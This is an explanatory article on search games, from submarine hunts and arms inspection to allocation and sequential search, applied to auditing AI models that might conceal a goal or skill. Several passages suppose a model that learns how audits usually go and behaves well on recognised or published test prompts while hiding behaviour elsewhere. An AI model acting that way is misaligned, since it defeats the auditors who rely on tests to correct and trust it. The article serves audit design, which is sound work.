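# Search games against an intelligent hider, and what they imply for auditing possibly deceptive AI models

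## Hide-and-seek as a game: players, strategies and guarantees

A search game is a mathematical model of hide-and-seek with two players: a hider, who picks a place and tries to escape detection, and a searcher, who has limited effort to find the hider. The theory grew out of anti-submarine warfare in the Second World War, and researchers have since applied it to smuggling, arms inspection and predators hunting prey. Its central question is how well a searcher can do against a hider who anticipates the search.

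An auditor of AI models can face the same question. Suppose a developer worries that a model has picked up an unwanted goal or skill. The auditor has a fixed budget of staff time and computing power, and the goal or skill could show up in many places, perhaps only in one language or only in long coding tasks. The model may also have learned from its training text how audits usually go, and if it has something to conceal, it could behave well wherever auditors tend to check. Whether any current model does this is a separate, empirical question, which researchers have begun to study by planting hidden behaviours in models and asking auditors to find them.

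Weapons inspectors had much the same problem sixty years earlier. Norris (1962), in *Studies in Search for a Conscious Evader*, started from an arms-control treaty under which inspectors visit the sites where a country could build forbidden weapons. The country might well be honouring the treaty, but the inspector has no reason to assume so, and Norris had the inspector plan as if a clandestine operation existed. An auditor who uses a search game makes the same assumption, so the game gives the chance of finding a hidden goal if there is one, but not the chance that there is one. Norris did not claim that the model was valid even for arms control, since it left out all the politics, and called the result "a game that is studied for its own sake".

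### Lost objects and hiders

Lost keys stay where they fell, whatever the searcher does. The searcher can therefore assign a prior probability $p_i$ to the keys being in each place $i$, and pick the search that works best if those probabilities are right. Much of the early work on submarine search took this approach. Schroeder (1966), in *Mathematical Models of Antisubmarine Tactics*, pointed out that most authors assumed the submarine's location followed a known and fixed probability distribution.

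A two-region example shows what goes wrong when the target can choose where to hide. Suppose the searcher has one look and thinks the target is equally likely to be in either region. A look in region 1 finds a target hidden there with probability 0.9, while a look in region 2 finds one hidden there with probability 0.3. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in region 1 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 in region 2, so region 1 is the right choice when searching for a lost object. But a hider who can do the same arithmetic goes to region 2, and the searcher's chance falls from 0.45 to zero. The prior may have been accurate for a target that ignored the search, but this hider anticipated where the searcher would look.

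The theory of searching for lost objects came before the theory of searching for hiders. During the Second World War, the US Navy's Operations Research Group, under the physicist Philip Morse, worked on the hunt for German submarines. Bernard Koopman's *Search and Screening* (1946) made such work an academic subject, as Hohzaki (2016) recounts in the survey *Search Games*. John von Neumann, who founded the theory of two-player zero-sum games in 1928, published two hide-and-seek games in 1953. Norris looked for papers on two-sided search and found none, so apparently missed them. Norris's report solves a game with two hiding places in which the searcher keeps looking until the evader is found. Four months later, Bram (1963), in *A 2-Player N-Region Search Game*, a memorandum for the US Navy, proved that the version with any number of regions and a hider who stays put also has a solution. Many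 accounts trace the field to Rufus Isaacs's book *Differential Games* (1965), in which the searcher moves along a path through continuous space, but Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, dates Bram's work earlier. Isaacs's game led Shmuel Gal to study search on networks in 1979, and Gal's book *Search Games* followed a year later.

### What a player can guarantee

In the simplest of these games, the hider chooses one of $n$ regions (also called boxes or cells) and stays there. If the hider is in region $i$, one look there finds them with probability $q_i$, the region's detection probability. A look in the wrong region finds nothing, and both players know all the $q_i$. The players compete over the payoff, which here is the probability that the searcher finds the hider. In games with repeated looks, the payoff is usually the expected time until that happens.

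The game is zero-sum, which means that one player's gain is the other's loss. Schroeder notes that nothing has to change hands, as long as one player wants the payoff as high as possible and the other wants it as low as possible. This assumption may not hold if the hider has aims besides staying hidden. A submarine usually has a mission, and a model with a concealed goal would presumably act on it at some point.

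A pure strategy is a single option chosen with certainty, and a mixed strategy is a choice made at random with stated probabilities. In the textbook *Game Theory, Alive*, Anna Karlin and Yuval Peres use a small betting game to show why a player would randomise. The hider puts either one coin in his left hand or two coins in his right. The chooser picks a hand and keeps whatever is in it. If neither player randomises, the chooser cannot guarantee that she wins anything, because the hand she picks may be empty, and the hider cannot guarantee that he loses less than one coin.

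Now suppose the hider uses his left hand two times in three. A chooser who picks left wins 1 × 2/3 of a coin on average, and one who picks right wins 2 × 1/3, which is the same. If she also picks left two times in three, she averages 2/3 of a coin wherever the money is. She can therefore guarantee herself an average of 2/3, and he can guarantee an average loss of no more than 2/3, so there is no longer a gap between their guarantees.

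Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. Each such game has a value, an average result that one player can guarantee whatever the opponent does and that the opponent can stop her from exceeding. A minimax strategy achieves such a guarantee by giving the best average result against the other side's most damaging choice. Karlin and Peres also state the theorem in a way that makes it sound much less obvious. If a searcher who knew the hider's probabilities in advance could always find a reply worth at least $V$, then there is one search strategy, chosen without knowing those probabilities, that is worth at least $V$ against every way of hiding.

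### One look

In the smallest search game, the searcher gets one look. Schroeder credits the solution to von Neumann's 1953 paper and derives it with linear programming, but a direct argument also works.

Let $x_i$ be the probability that the searcher looks in region $i$. A hider in region $i$ then faces a probability $x_i q_i$ of detection, and a well-informed hider goes wherever this product is smallest. To raise the smallest product, the searcher has to take probability away from regions where the product is larger. This keeps helping until all the products are equal. Call their common size $v$. Then $x_i = v/q_i$, and since the $x_i$ must add up to 1,

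$$v = \frac{1}{\sum_j 1/q_j}.$$

The hider can do the same sum from the other side. If it hides in region $i$ with probability $y_i$, a look there succeeds with probability $y_i q_i$, and the hider wants the largest of these products to be as small as possible. That again makes them equal, with $y_i = v/q_i$ and the same $v$. The searcher can guarantee at least $v$ and the hider can hold the searcher to $v$, so $v$ is the value. Both players choose each region with probability proportional to $1/q_i$. (If some region has $q_i = 0$, the hider simply goes there and the value is zero.)

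With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_2 = 0.3$, the reciprocals are 1.111 and 3.333, which add up to 4.444, so the value is 1/4.444 = 0.225. The searcher looks in region 1 with probability 0.225/0.9 = 0.25 and in region 2 with probability 0.225/0.3 = 0.75. The table compares this strategy with some simpler ones.

| Searcher's strategy | Chance of detection, hider in region 1 | Chance of detection, hider in region 2 | Worst case |
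|---|---|---|---|
| Always region 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Always region 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Each region half the time | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Region 1 one time in four, region 2 three times in four | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

The searcher spends three looks in four in region 2, where the hider is harder to find, because the hider would otherwise go there. The extra looks make region 2 no safer than the other region. The hider cannot simply stay in region 2, because a searcher who expected that would always look there and succeed with probability 0.3.

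Suppose the hider reads the searcher's instructions and learns the probabilities, one quarter and three quarters. Its chance of detection is 0.225 in either region, so the knowledge doesn't help it. The same holds for any minimax strategy, because the guarantee already covers the hider's most damaging reply. Schroeder concluded that a naval force hunting a submarine can keep using the same optimal strategy after the submarine has discovered it.

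The seeker must, however, keep the result of the random draw secret. A hider who knows that today's look will be in region 2 can hide in region 1 and be safe. In this model, then, an auditor could publish the full list of tests and the probability of running each one, but would have to keep the draw secret and make a new one for every audit. *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route* (2026) studies one of the cases in between, as its title indicates.

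The guarantee is weak in absolute terms, since the searcher in the example still misses the hider 77.5 percent of the time. The minimax searcher also has exactly the same 0.225 chance of success against every hider, including one who plays badly. If the hider picks the two regions with equal probability, a searcher who knows this can find the hider with probability 0.45 by always looking in region 1, while the minimax searcher stays at 0.225.

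Because the formula adds up reciprocals, a single hard region can dominate it. Suppose there are ten regions, nine with a detection probability of 0.9 and one with 0.05. The nine easy regions contribute 9/0.9 = 10 to the sum and the hard one contributes 1/0.05 = 20, so the value is 1/30, or about 0.033, and the searcher goes to the hard region two times in three. Perfect detection in all nine easy regions would raise the value only to 1/29, about 0.034, while improving the hard region from 0.05 to 0.10 would raise it to 1/20, or 0.05. An auditor who expects an intelligent hider therefore has good reason to improve the weakest test first, even if the improvement looks small.

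The same solution applies in some other settings. Hohzaki states it for a searcher who never misses but earns a different reward in each region, with the rewards replacing the $q_i$. An auditor could combine the two by multiplying each detection probability by how much a discovery there would matter, but the value of the game would then be an expected reward, not a probability of detection. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (2017) describes a predator-prey game by Gal and Casas in which the predator can inspect up to $k$ locations, and its chance of catching prey it finds depends on the location. When $k = 1$, this is the same as the one-look game.

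### Looks that cover several regions

The games so far assume that searching one region cannot find a hider in the next. Schroeder thought this assumption badly wrong for submarines and worked out an example without it. A submarine must pass through a channel, which the searcher divides into 15 cells in a line. A detection device finds a submarine in its own cell with probability 0.9, one cell away with probability 0.815, two cells away with 0.603, three cells away with 0.367, and with lower probabilities farther away. The searcher's best strategy puts about 63 percent of the effort into cells 2 and 14, next to the two ends, and the rest into cells 6, 8 and 10. It concentrates effort near the ends because devices can reach the end cells from only one side. Based on Schroeder's detection figures, the value of the game is about 0.27. If each device covered only its own cell, the searcher would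 spread the effort evenly and the value would be 0.9/15 = 0.06.

Von Neumann's second game of 1953 makes the overlap more extreme. The hider picks a cell in a square grid, and the searcher picks an entire row or column. If the line includes the hider's cell, the searcher collects the amount written there. *The Hide and Seek Game of Von Neumann* (Flood, 1968) solves a small case with 2 and 10 in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row. The hider should use the cell worth 1 with probability 10/11, the cell worth 10 with probability 1/11, and the other two never. Those two cells share no row or column, so every line covers exactly one of them and earns the searcher 10/11 on average. The hider should sometimes use the cell worth 10 because, if it always used the cell worth 1, the searcher could collect 1 every time.

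Karlin and Peres treat the case where every hiding place is worth the same and searching the right place always finds the hider. A police officer travels along one street or avenue, and a robber hides in a safehouse at one of the intersections. The officer's best strategy is to find the smallest set of roads that together pass every safehouse and pick one of those roads at random. If the set has $m$ roads, the value of the game is $1/m$, however many safehouses there are.

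The officer's half of that argument does not depend on the street grid. If an auditor has ten tests that together cover a thousand possible hiding places, picking one test at random guarantees at least a one-in-ten chance of finding the hider, provided that the tests never miss. If each test covered only one place, the guarantee would be one in a thousand.

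## Dividing a fixed budget among regions

An auditor with six weeks of staff time can spend some of it on every region, unlike a searcher who gets a single look and has to choose one. In the allocation game, the searcher divides a total effort $X$ among $n$ regions, giving $x_i$ to region $i$, while the hider picks one region and stays there. The effort could be hours of work, computing power or test prompts, as long as the searcher can divide it finely.

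The usual model assumes that a small amount of effort $dx$ in the hider's region $i$ finds the hider with probability $a_i\,dx$, however much searching came before it, where $a_i$ is the region's detection rate. The chances of a miss multiply, so the hider is still undetected after effort $x_i$ with probability $e^{-a_i x_i}$, and the detection function is $1 - e^{-a_i x_i}$. At a rate of 1, one unit of effort finds the hider with probability 0.632, two units with probability 0.865 and three with probability 0.950. Iida, Hohzaki and Sato (1994), in *Hide-and-Search Game with the Risk Criterion*, point out that this assumption implies a random search within each region. Later effort therefore achieves less, because some of it covers ground already searched.

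Koopman had posed the same problem for a target whose location has a known prior distribution. According to Hohzaki's survey, his version was also the original problem in the wider field of resource allocation. In the search game, the hider considers how the searcher will divide the effort before choosing a region.

### Equal detection, unequal effort

Suppose the hider knows the allocation. It goes to the region with the smallest chance of detection, which is the one with the smallest $a_i x_i$. As in the one-look game, the searcher can keep raising that minimum until all the products are equal. If their common size is $c$, then $x_i = c/a_i$. The efforts add up to $X$, so $c = X/S$, where $S = \sum_j 1/a_j$. The searcher therefore guarantees a detection probability of

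$$v = 1 - e^{-X/S}, \qquad \text{using} \quad x_i = \frac{X}{a_i S}.$$

To see that no searcher can guarantee more, let the hider choose region $i$ with probability $y_i = 1/(a_i S)$. Whatever the allocation, the probability that the hider escapes is then

$$\sum_i y_i e^{-a_i x_i} \;\ge\; e^{-\sum_i y_i a_i x_i} \;=\; e^{-\sum_i x_i/S} \;=\; e^{-X/S}.$$

The first step uses Jensen's inequality, by which an average of exponentials is at least as large as the exponential of the average. The hider can hold every allocation to $v$, so it can also hold any random mixture of them to $v$, and $v$ is therefore the value of the game. Nakai (1988), in *Search Models with Continuous Effort under Various Criteria*, proved the same result with the Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard tool of constrained optimisation.

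Suppose three regions have rates 1, 1 and 1/2, and the budget is 4. The reciprocals of the rates are 1, 1 and 2, so $S = 4$ and $X/S = 1$. The searcher puts 1 unit into each of the first two regions and 2 units into the third, and finds the hider with probability 0.632 wherever it is. The hider chooses the regions with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

| Effort in regions 1, 2 and 3 | Detection in region 1 or 2 | Detection in region 3 | Worst case |
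|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 0 | 0.865 | 0 | 0 |
| 4/3 in each | 0.736 | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |

The minimax strategy divides the auditor's hours so that the chance of detection is the same in every region. This means equal hours only if the regions have equal detection rates. If the rates differ, equal hours let the hider choose a region where detection is less likely.

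The sum $S$ is the total effort needed to bring every region up to 0.632. Doubling the budget in the example raises the value to 0.865. Adding a fourth region with a rate of 1/4 doubles $S$ to 8 and lowers the value to 0.393, even though the searcher is no worse at searching the first three. If the searcher left the fourth region off the list, they would still compute 0.632, but a hider who knew about that region would be safe there.

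The searcher doesn't need to know the budget in advance. The chance of missing the hider is the same whichever region the hider is in, so finding nothing leaves the probabilities at 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The searcher can therefore search all three regions side by side, in the proportions 1:1:2, and stop when the money runs out. Iida and colleagues derive this property and note that the same proportions solve an earlier game by Gittins, in which the searcher continues until the hider is found and wants to keep the expected cost low.

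### When some regions matter more

A hider that escapes detection may do more damage in one region than in another. Suppose the hider gains $s_i$ if it goes undetected in region $i$ and nothing if it is detected. Its expected gain from hiding in region $i$ is then $s_i e^{-a_i x_i}$, and the searcher wants to minimize the largest of these expected gains.

The searcher starts with the region where the stake is highest, since an informed hider would go there. Effort in that region lowers the hider's expected gain until it matches the second-highest stake. From then on the searcher has to push down both regions together, until they reach the third-highest stake, and so on. When the budget runs out, all the searched regions have the same expected gain $r$, and the regions that the searcher hasn't reached have stakes no higher than $r$. Solving $s_i e^{-a_i x_i} = r$ gives

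$$x_i = \frac{1}{a_i}\ln\frac{s_i}{r} \;\text{ if } s_i > r, \qquad x_i = 0 \;\text{ otherwise},$$

and the cut-off $r$ is the number that makes these efforts add up to $X$. There is exactly one such number, because the total effort rises steadily from zero as $r$ falls from the highest stake towards zero.

The hider can guarantee itself $r$ by using only the regions above the cut-off, again with probabilities proportional to $1/a_i$. Let $S_r$ be the sum of $1/a_i$ over those regions. By the same inequality as before, the hider's expected gain against any allocation satisfies

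$$\sum_i y_i s_i e^{-a_i x_i} \;\ge\; \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{S_r}\Big[\sum_i \frac{\ln s_i}{a_i} - X\Big]\right) = r,$$

where the sums run over the regions above the cut-off, and the last step uses the fact that the searcher's efforts add up to $X$.

In the three-region example, let the stakes be 10, 1 and 1. With a budget of 4, the cut-off is 0.654 and the efforts are 2.73, 0.42 and 0.85. The searcher now finds a hider in region 1 with probability 0.935 and a hider in either of the others with probability 0.346. Under the earlier allocation of 1, 1 and 2 units, a hider in region 1 would have expected to gain 3.68. The hider's probabilities are still 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, because the searcher's extra effort in region 1 offsets its higher stake.

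With a budget of 2, the searcher spends all of it in region 1. The hider still goes there because it expects to gain $10e^{-2} \approx 1.35$, more than the 1 it could be sure of gaining elsewhere. So leaving a region unsearched isn't always a mistake. In this example, the searcher should put nothing into the other two regions until the budget passes $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 units.

Hohzaki (2007), in *A Multi-Stage Search Allocation Game with the Payoff of Detection Probability*, derived this solution from a game in which the evader moves between rounds. In that game, the stake $s_i$ is the evader's chance of surviving the remaining rounds if it gets through the current one in region $i$. His version also lets a unit of effort in region $i$ use up $c_i$ of the budget, which replaces $1/a_i$ with $c_i/a_i$ in the hider's probabilities and in the equation for the budget. He suggested that the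 model might help with debugging, because a programmer could estimate the worst-case workload by treating the bug as if it were malicious. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2010), in *Tracking evasive objects via a search allocation game*, apply the same method, which they call water-filling, to planning searches by drones.

There is also a cut-off when the searcher cannot divide a look among regions. *Two hide-search games with rapid strategies for multiple parallel searches* (Creasey, 2022) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each pick a number from 1 to 10. Bob pays Alice her number in dollars unless the numbers match, in which case she pays him 10 dollars. If both play optimally, Alice wins about 4.44 dollars on average, and neither player ever picks a number below 5. Bob favours higher numbers, picking 10 with probability 0.28 and 5 with probability 0.04. Alice slightly favours lower ones,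 picking 5 with probability 0.19 and 10 with probability 0.14.

The best allocation depends heavily on whether the numbers assigned to regions measure the damage from a hider who escapes or the reward for finding one. In the version Iida and colleagues solve, the searcher earns $R_i$ for finding the hider in region $i$, so the hider prefers regions where a discovery is worth little, and the searcher has to put more effort there. If the searcher spends the whole budget, the best allocation makes the expected reward, $R_i(1 - e^{-a_i x_i})$, equal across regions. With rewards of 10, 1 and 1 in the three-region example, the efforts are 0.08, 1.31 and 2.62. The first region gets 2 percent of the budget, compared with more than two thirds when the 10 measured potential damage.

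The two games rest on different assumptions about a miss. In the game with rewards, an undetected hider is equally harmless wherever it hides. That seems the wrong assumption for an auditor worried about a dangerous skill. An auditing team that scored itself by the severity of the faults it found, and planned for the worst case, could end up checking mainly for trivial ones.

A similar formula covers regions where no amount of effort guarantees success. In *Allocation Games*, Garnaev (2000) sets up a game in which the chance of detection in region $i$ levels off at some ceiling below 1. The ceiling plays the same role in the formula as the reward. Suppose there are two regions with a rate of 1, and the ceiling is 1 in the first but only 0.2 in the second. With a budget of 4, the searcher should put about 3.8 units into the second region, and the value is still only 0.195. Further effort is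 then nearly worthless, and the searcher would do better to look for a new method.

Iida and colleagues also charge the searcher for effort, and show that the searcher should not search at all if the ratios $c_i/(a_i R_i)$ add up to 1 or more, where $c_i$ is the cost per unit of effort in region $i$, $a_i$ is the detection rate and $R_i$ is the reward. With ten regions, each with a cost of 1, a rate of 1 and a reward of 8, the ratios add up to 1.25. If the searcher knew where the hider was, effort there would initially return 8 per unit, more than it costs. But a hider who picks a region at random reduces the initial return to 0.8 per unit, which is less than the cost.

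### When a fixed plan is enough

The searcher in the allocation game can use the same plan, "1, 1 and 2 units", every time, whereas the searcher in the one-look game had to randomise and keep the result of the draw secret. A hider who reads the allocation plan in advance still faces a detection probability of 0.632.

The searcher gains nothing by randomizing, because search effort has diminishing returns. Consider two regions with a detection rate of 1 and a budget of 2. A searcher who tosses a coin and puts both units into one region finds the hider with probability 0.5 × 0.865 = 0.432. Averaging the two allocations, which puts 1 unit into each region, raises this to 0.632. Whenever each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, the average of several allocations does at least as well in every region as a random choice among them. *The true detection probability versus the subjective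 detection probability* (2026) calls a detection function "regular" if it starts at zero and its marginal return is continuous, positive and strictly decreasing. The exponential detection function is regular. Iida and colleagues study another game with exponential detection and use a theorem on strictly convex games to show that the searcher has only one optimal strategy, which involves no randomness.

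The hider still has to randomise. If it always hid in region 3 in the example above, a searcher who knew this would put all 4 units there and find it with probability 0.865.

The argument covers publishing the amount of effort in each region, but an auditor should be careful about publishing the exact test prompts, which would in effect make each prompt a region of its own. The exponential formula assumes random search inside each region. If the hider could recognise the published prompts and behave well on them, further testing with the same list would find nothing, and the formula would no longer apply.

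### When the searcher has to randomise

Some regions must be searched completely or not at all. Suppose there are ten such regions, the searcher has time for three, and a complete search of the hider's region always finds it. If the searcher always chooses the same three, a hider who knows this goes to one of the other seven and escapes every time. If the searcher chooses three at random, the probability of finding the hider is 0.3.

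Gal and Casas solved the general version, with imperfect detection, for their predator and prey in *Succession of hide–seek and pursuit–evasion at heterogeneous locations*. The searcher makes $k$ looks, at most one in each region, and a look in the right region succeeds with probability $q_i$. The searcher wants to include region $i$ in the search with probability $k/(q_i \sum_j 1/q_j)$, which makes detection equal everywhere. But for a region with very low $q_i$ this number may exceed 1, and then the best the searcher can do is to look there every time. The value is therefore

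$$v = \min\left(\frac{k}{\sum_j 1/q_j},\; q_{\min}\right),$$

where $q_{\min}$ is the smallest detection probability. In the earlier example of nine easy regions and one with a detection probability of 0.05, a second look raises the value from 0.033 to 0.05, and the other eight add nothing, because the hider simply stays in the hard region. In the allocation game more effort always helps a little. Here the searcher cannot return to a region, so only a better test of the hard region would help.

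The searcher also has to turn these probabilities into sets of regions to search. Creasey gives a fast method for drawing a set in which each region appears with the right probability. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2023) shows that the searcher can draw from a list of sets whose length grows only in proportion to the number of regions. An inspectorate could set its daily schedule by drawing at random from such a list.

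The problem is more complicated when regions take different times to search. *A Normal Form Game Model of Search and Pursuit* (Alpern and Lee, 2018) gives an example with four locations that take 5, 3, 4 and 7 units of time to search, with success probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.4 if the hider is there. A searcher with 7 units can search the 5-unit location, the 7-unit location, or both of the others. The best mixture uses these options with probabilities 12/23, 3/23 and 8/23, and the value of the game, which is the searcher's chance of success when both sides play optimally, is 6/115, or about 0.052. The hider never uses the 3-unit location because the searcher always visits it together with the 4-unit one, where success is less likely.

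Extra time may then not help until there is enough to search another useful combination of locations. In a second example by Alpern and Lee, five locations take from 1 to 5 hours to search, and the slower ones are also harder. The value is 0.055 with 5 or 6 hours. It rises from 0.067 with 8 hours to 0.097 with 9, and stays at 0.1, the success probability in the hardest location, from 10 hours onwards.

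The paper gives a simpler rule for two types of region. Suppose a fugitive is hiding in an apartment complex with 20 small rooms, which take an hour each to search and have a success probability of 0.8, and 2 parking areas, which take 5 hours each and have a success probability of 0.5. To find the value, divide the time available by the sum, across all 22 regions, of search time divided by success probability. With 10 hours, this gives 10/(20/0.8 + 10/0.5) = 10/45, or 0.222. The searcher should visit 0.89 parking areas on average and spend the remaining time on rooms, choosing at random within each type. Only the average matters, so the searcher can visit one parking area eight times out of nine and none otherwise.

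### Spreading thinly or searching a few regions well

Many real searches probably fall between these cases. The searcher can divide the effort, but a very small amount in one region may achieve nothing. Testing a model in another language might provide some information from the first prompt, while testing its behaviour as an office assistant might provide none until the auditor has built a complete simulated office.

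Suppose again that there are ten regions and the searcher has 3 units of effort. In the first column of results below, detection is exponential at a rate of 1. In the second, the first half unit of effort in any region finds nothing and detection then grows as before, so the detection function is $1 - e^{-(x - 0.5)}$ for effort $x$ above 0.5.

| Plan | Exponential detection | First half unit finds nothing |
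|---|---|---|
| 0.3 units in every region | 0.259 | 0 |
| 1 unit in each of 3 random regions | 0.190 | 0.118 |
| 1.5 units in each of 2 random regions | 0.155 | 0.126 |
| 3 units in 1 random region | 0.095 | 0.092 |

With exponential detection, spreading the effort evenly across all regions gives a detection probability of 0.259, against 0.190 for searching three random regions. The order reverses if the first half unit of effort in each region goes to set-up, because the evenly spread search never gets past set-up and finds nothing. The searcher then has to concentrate on a few regions and keep the hider from learning which ones.

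For identical regions, the effort to aim for in each searched region is the amount that maximizes the ratio of detection probability to effort, which is about 1.36 units with the half-unit set-up cost. If an equal share of the budget is smaller than that, the searcher should pick some regions at random and give each roughly 1.36 units. If an equal share is larger, the searcher should cover every region equally and can announce the plan. For example, a budget of 15 units allows 1.5 in each of the ten regions and guarantees a detection probability of 0.632 without any randomness. With exponential detection, the first bit of effort in a region is always the most productive, so spreading effort across all regions is best at any budget.

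An auditor would therefore want to know roughly how much effort a test needs before it starts to work. A team with a small budget and tests that need a lot of effort has to rely on surprise, while a team with a larger budget may be able to publish what it does.

### Several hidden items

A model could have more than one hidden behaviour, just as smugglers usually hide more than one package. Bahamondes and Dahan solve a game in which each location holds a limited number of items, and an inspection either finds everything there, with a known probability, or finds nothing. The searcher wants to leave as few items undetected as possible. With one item and one inspection, this is the one-look game.

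With more items, the hider may fill the places it prefers. Suppose a cupboard has room for one item, two warehouses have room for five each, and an inspection of any of them succeeds with probability 0.5. The hider has six items and the searcher has one inspection. By their formulas, the hider should put one item in the cupboard and an average of 2.5 in each warehouse, and the searcher should choose between the two warehouses with equal probability and never open the cupboard. The searcher can work out that the cupboard is full, but opening it would find only half an item on average, while inspecting a warehouse would find 1.25.

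This conclusion depends on scoring the search by the number of items found. If finding one item were enough to raise an alarm, the hider would do best to keep everything in one location with enough room, because each additional location would give the searcher another chance to find something. The game would then be the same as with a single item.

The task is much harder for a searcher who must find everything. Researchers call these problems caching games. In *Discrete and Continuous Caching Games* (2023), the hider distributes $d$ treasures among $n$ boxes and may put several in the same box. If the searcher can query only one box at a time, success requires guessing the exact arrangement, and the value is 1 divided by the number of possible arrangements, $\binom{n+d-1}{d}$. For 3 treasures in 10 boxes, that is 1 in 220. *All or Nothing Caching Games with Bounded Queries* (2017) gives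 the value for some games with larger queries.

In a related game, the hider buries objects and the searcher has a limited amount of digging to divide among the holes. Researchers had solved the game for 2 objects in 2 or 3 locations, and *The solution to an open problem for a caching game* (2015) completed the solution for 2 objects in 4 locations. *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (2017) is about searchers who keep going until they have found every object. In one version, they have to open a box again for each object it contains. A hider with five balls and two boxes, one that costs 10 dollars to open and one that costs 1 dollar, therefore has to decide how many balls to put in each.

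## Searching one region at a time when a look can miss

In the allocation game, the searcher can work on every region at once, so the amount of effort in each region matters but the order doesn't. An auditing team with a single test rig has to look in one region at a time, and may have to return to a region where an earlier look missed the hider. In the sequential game, the hider again stays in one of $n$ regions, and the searcher works through an endless list of regions until a look succeeds. A look in region $i$ takes time $t_i$, which both players know, and its detection probability is still $q_i$, no matter how many earlier looks there have failed. Because the searcher never gives up, the hider can only delay detection, and the payoff is the expected time until detection.

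Independence between failures is a strong assumption for an auditor. Rerunning a test with fresh prompts might count as a new look, but if the test never triggers the hidden behaviour, every run will miss it. The model also lets the searcher switch between regions without penalty. Clarkson and Lin (2023), in *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations*, consider this reasonable for searches in cyberspace but not everywhere.

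Two simple strategies give rough limits on the value of this game. Even a searcher who knew that the hider was in region $i$ would need $1/q_i$ looks on average, taking time $t_i/q_i$. The hider can therefore guarantee at least the largest $t_i/q_i$ by hiding in that region. The searcher can repeat the one-look strategy with a fresh random draw each time, which finds the hider in an average time of $\sum_i t_i/q_i$ wherever it is. With detection probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 and looks that take one unit of time, the value must lie between 3.33 and 4.44, and it is about 3.87. The searcher does better than 4.44 by keeping track of which looks have failed.

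### Where to look next

Suppose for the moment that the searcher knows the probability $p_i$ that the hider is in each region. If $m_i$ looks in region $i$ have failed so far, the next look should go to the region with the largest value of

$$\frac{p_i\,(1-q_i)^{m_i}\,q_i}{t_i}.$$

The numerator is the probability, judged before the search began, that the hider is in region $i$, escapes the first $m_i$ looks there and is caught by the next one. Dividing by $t_i$ gives the probability per unit of time. The searcher could also update the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every failed look and search wherever the current chance of success per unit of time is highest. This gives the same order, because updating divides every region's ratio by the same total.

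Comparing the two possible orders of two successive looks in different regions shows why the rule works. Suppose one look takes time $s$ and has probability $a$ of being the look that finds the hider, and the other takes time $t$ and has probability $b$. Putting the $s$ look first delays the other by $s$, which adds $bs$ to the expected search time. The opposite order adds $at$. So the look with the higher ratio of probability to time should come first.

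Lidbetter presents a graphical proof that W. L. Black published in 1965. A graph of the probability that the hider is still undetected against time is a descending staircase, and the area under it is the expected search time. A straight line runs from the top left corner of each step to the top left corner of the next. The triangle above the line has a base equal to the time the look takes and a height equal to the probability that this look finds the hider. Any search with a finite expected time must keep returning to every region, so all such searches contain the same triangles in different orders, with the same total area. Only the area below the sloping lines depends on the order, and it is smallest when the steepest lines come first. The steepness of each line is the ratio in the formula. Repeated looks in one region have lower and lower ratios, so this order never puts a second look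 before the first.

In the example with detection probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, suppose the hider is equally likely to be in either region. The ratios are 0.45 and 0.15, so the searcher starts in region 1. If the look fails, the probability that the hider is there drops from 0.5 to 0.09. The searcher then looks in region 2 four times before trying region 1 again.

David Blackwell is usually credited with this rule, which Norris and Bram also proved independently. It is a special case of the Gittins index, a method for deciding which of several uncertain projects to work on next. Researchers now call a list of looks that follows the rule a Gittins search sequence.

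### Leaving the searcher indifferent

A hider facing such a searcher has an obvious strategy, which is to make every region equally attractive at the start. This means choosing the probabilities so that all the $p_i q_i/t_i$ are equal:

$$p_i = \frac{t_i/q_i}{\sum_j t_j/q_j}.$$

This is the equalising strategy, in which the hider chooses each region with probability proportional to $t_i/q_i$, the average time a searcher looking only there would take to find the hider. If all looks take the same time, these are the hider's optimal probabilities from the one-look game, 0.25 and 0.75 in the example.

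The equalising strategy is optimal if all $n$ regions have the same detection probability $q$ and every look takes one unit of time. The hider then picks each region with probability $1/n$. By the rule above, the searcher's best reply looks once in every region, in any order. If the whole round fails, each region has had one failed look, so the probabilities are back at $1/n$ and the searcher starts again. On average, $(1-q)/q$ rounds fail before the successful one, and each failed round takes $n$ units of time. In the successful round, the hider's region is equally likely to come first, second or in any other position, which adds $(n+1)/2$ on average. The expected time is therefore

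$$\frac{1-q}{q}\,n + \frac{n+1}{2} = \frac{n}{q} - \frac{n-1}{2}.$$

The searcher can guarantee the same number. They arrange the regions in a circle, pick a random starting point, and go round the circle until they find the hider. Whichever region the hider is in, its position in the round is again equally likely to be any number from 1 to $n$. Lidbetter credits this solution to William Ruckle (1991). The searcher can also pick a new starting point for every round. Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023), in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game*, show that one coin toss is enough to randomize the search. The toss decides between a fixed order and its reverse, and a region that comes third from the front in one comes third from the back in the other.

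With ten regions and a detection probability of 0.5, the value is 20 − 4.5 = 15.5 looks. A searcher who always went through the regions in the same order would need 20 looks on average to find a hider in the last one. The random start saves $(n-1)/2$ looks in the worst case, whatever the detection probability. This saving matters most when looks rarely miss. With perfect detection, it cuts the average from 10 looks to 5.5. If each look succeeds only one time in ten, the average falls from 100 to 95.5, and an auditor would gain far more from a better test than from a less predictable schedule.

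The equalising strategy is also optimal if the look times differ, as long as the detection probabilities are equal. Writing $T$ for the total time of one round, Bui and colleagues show that the value is

$$\frac{T}{q} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i<j} t_i t_j.$$

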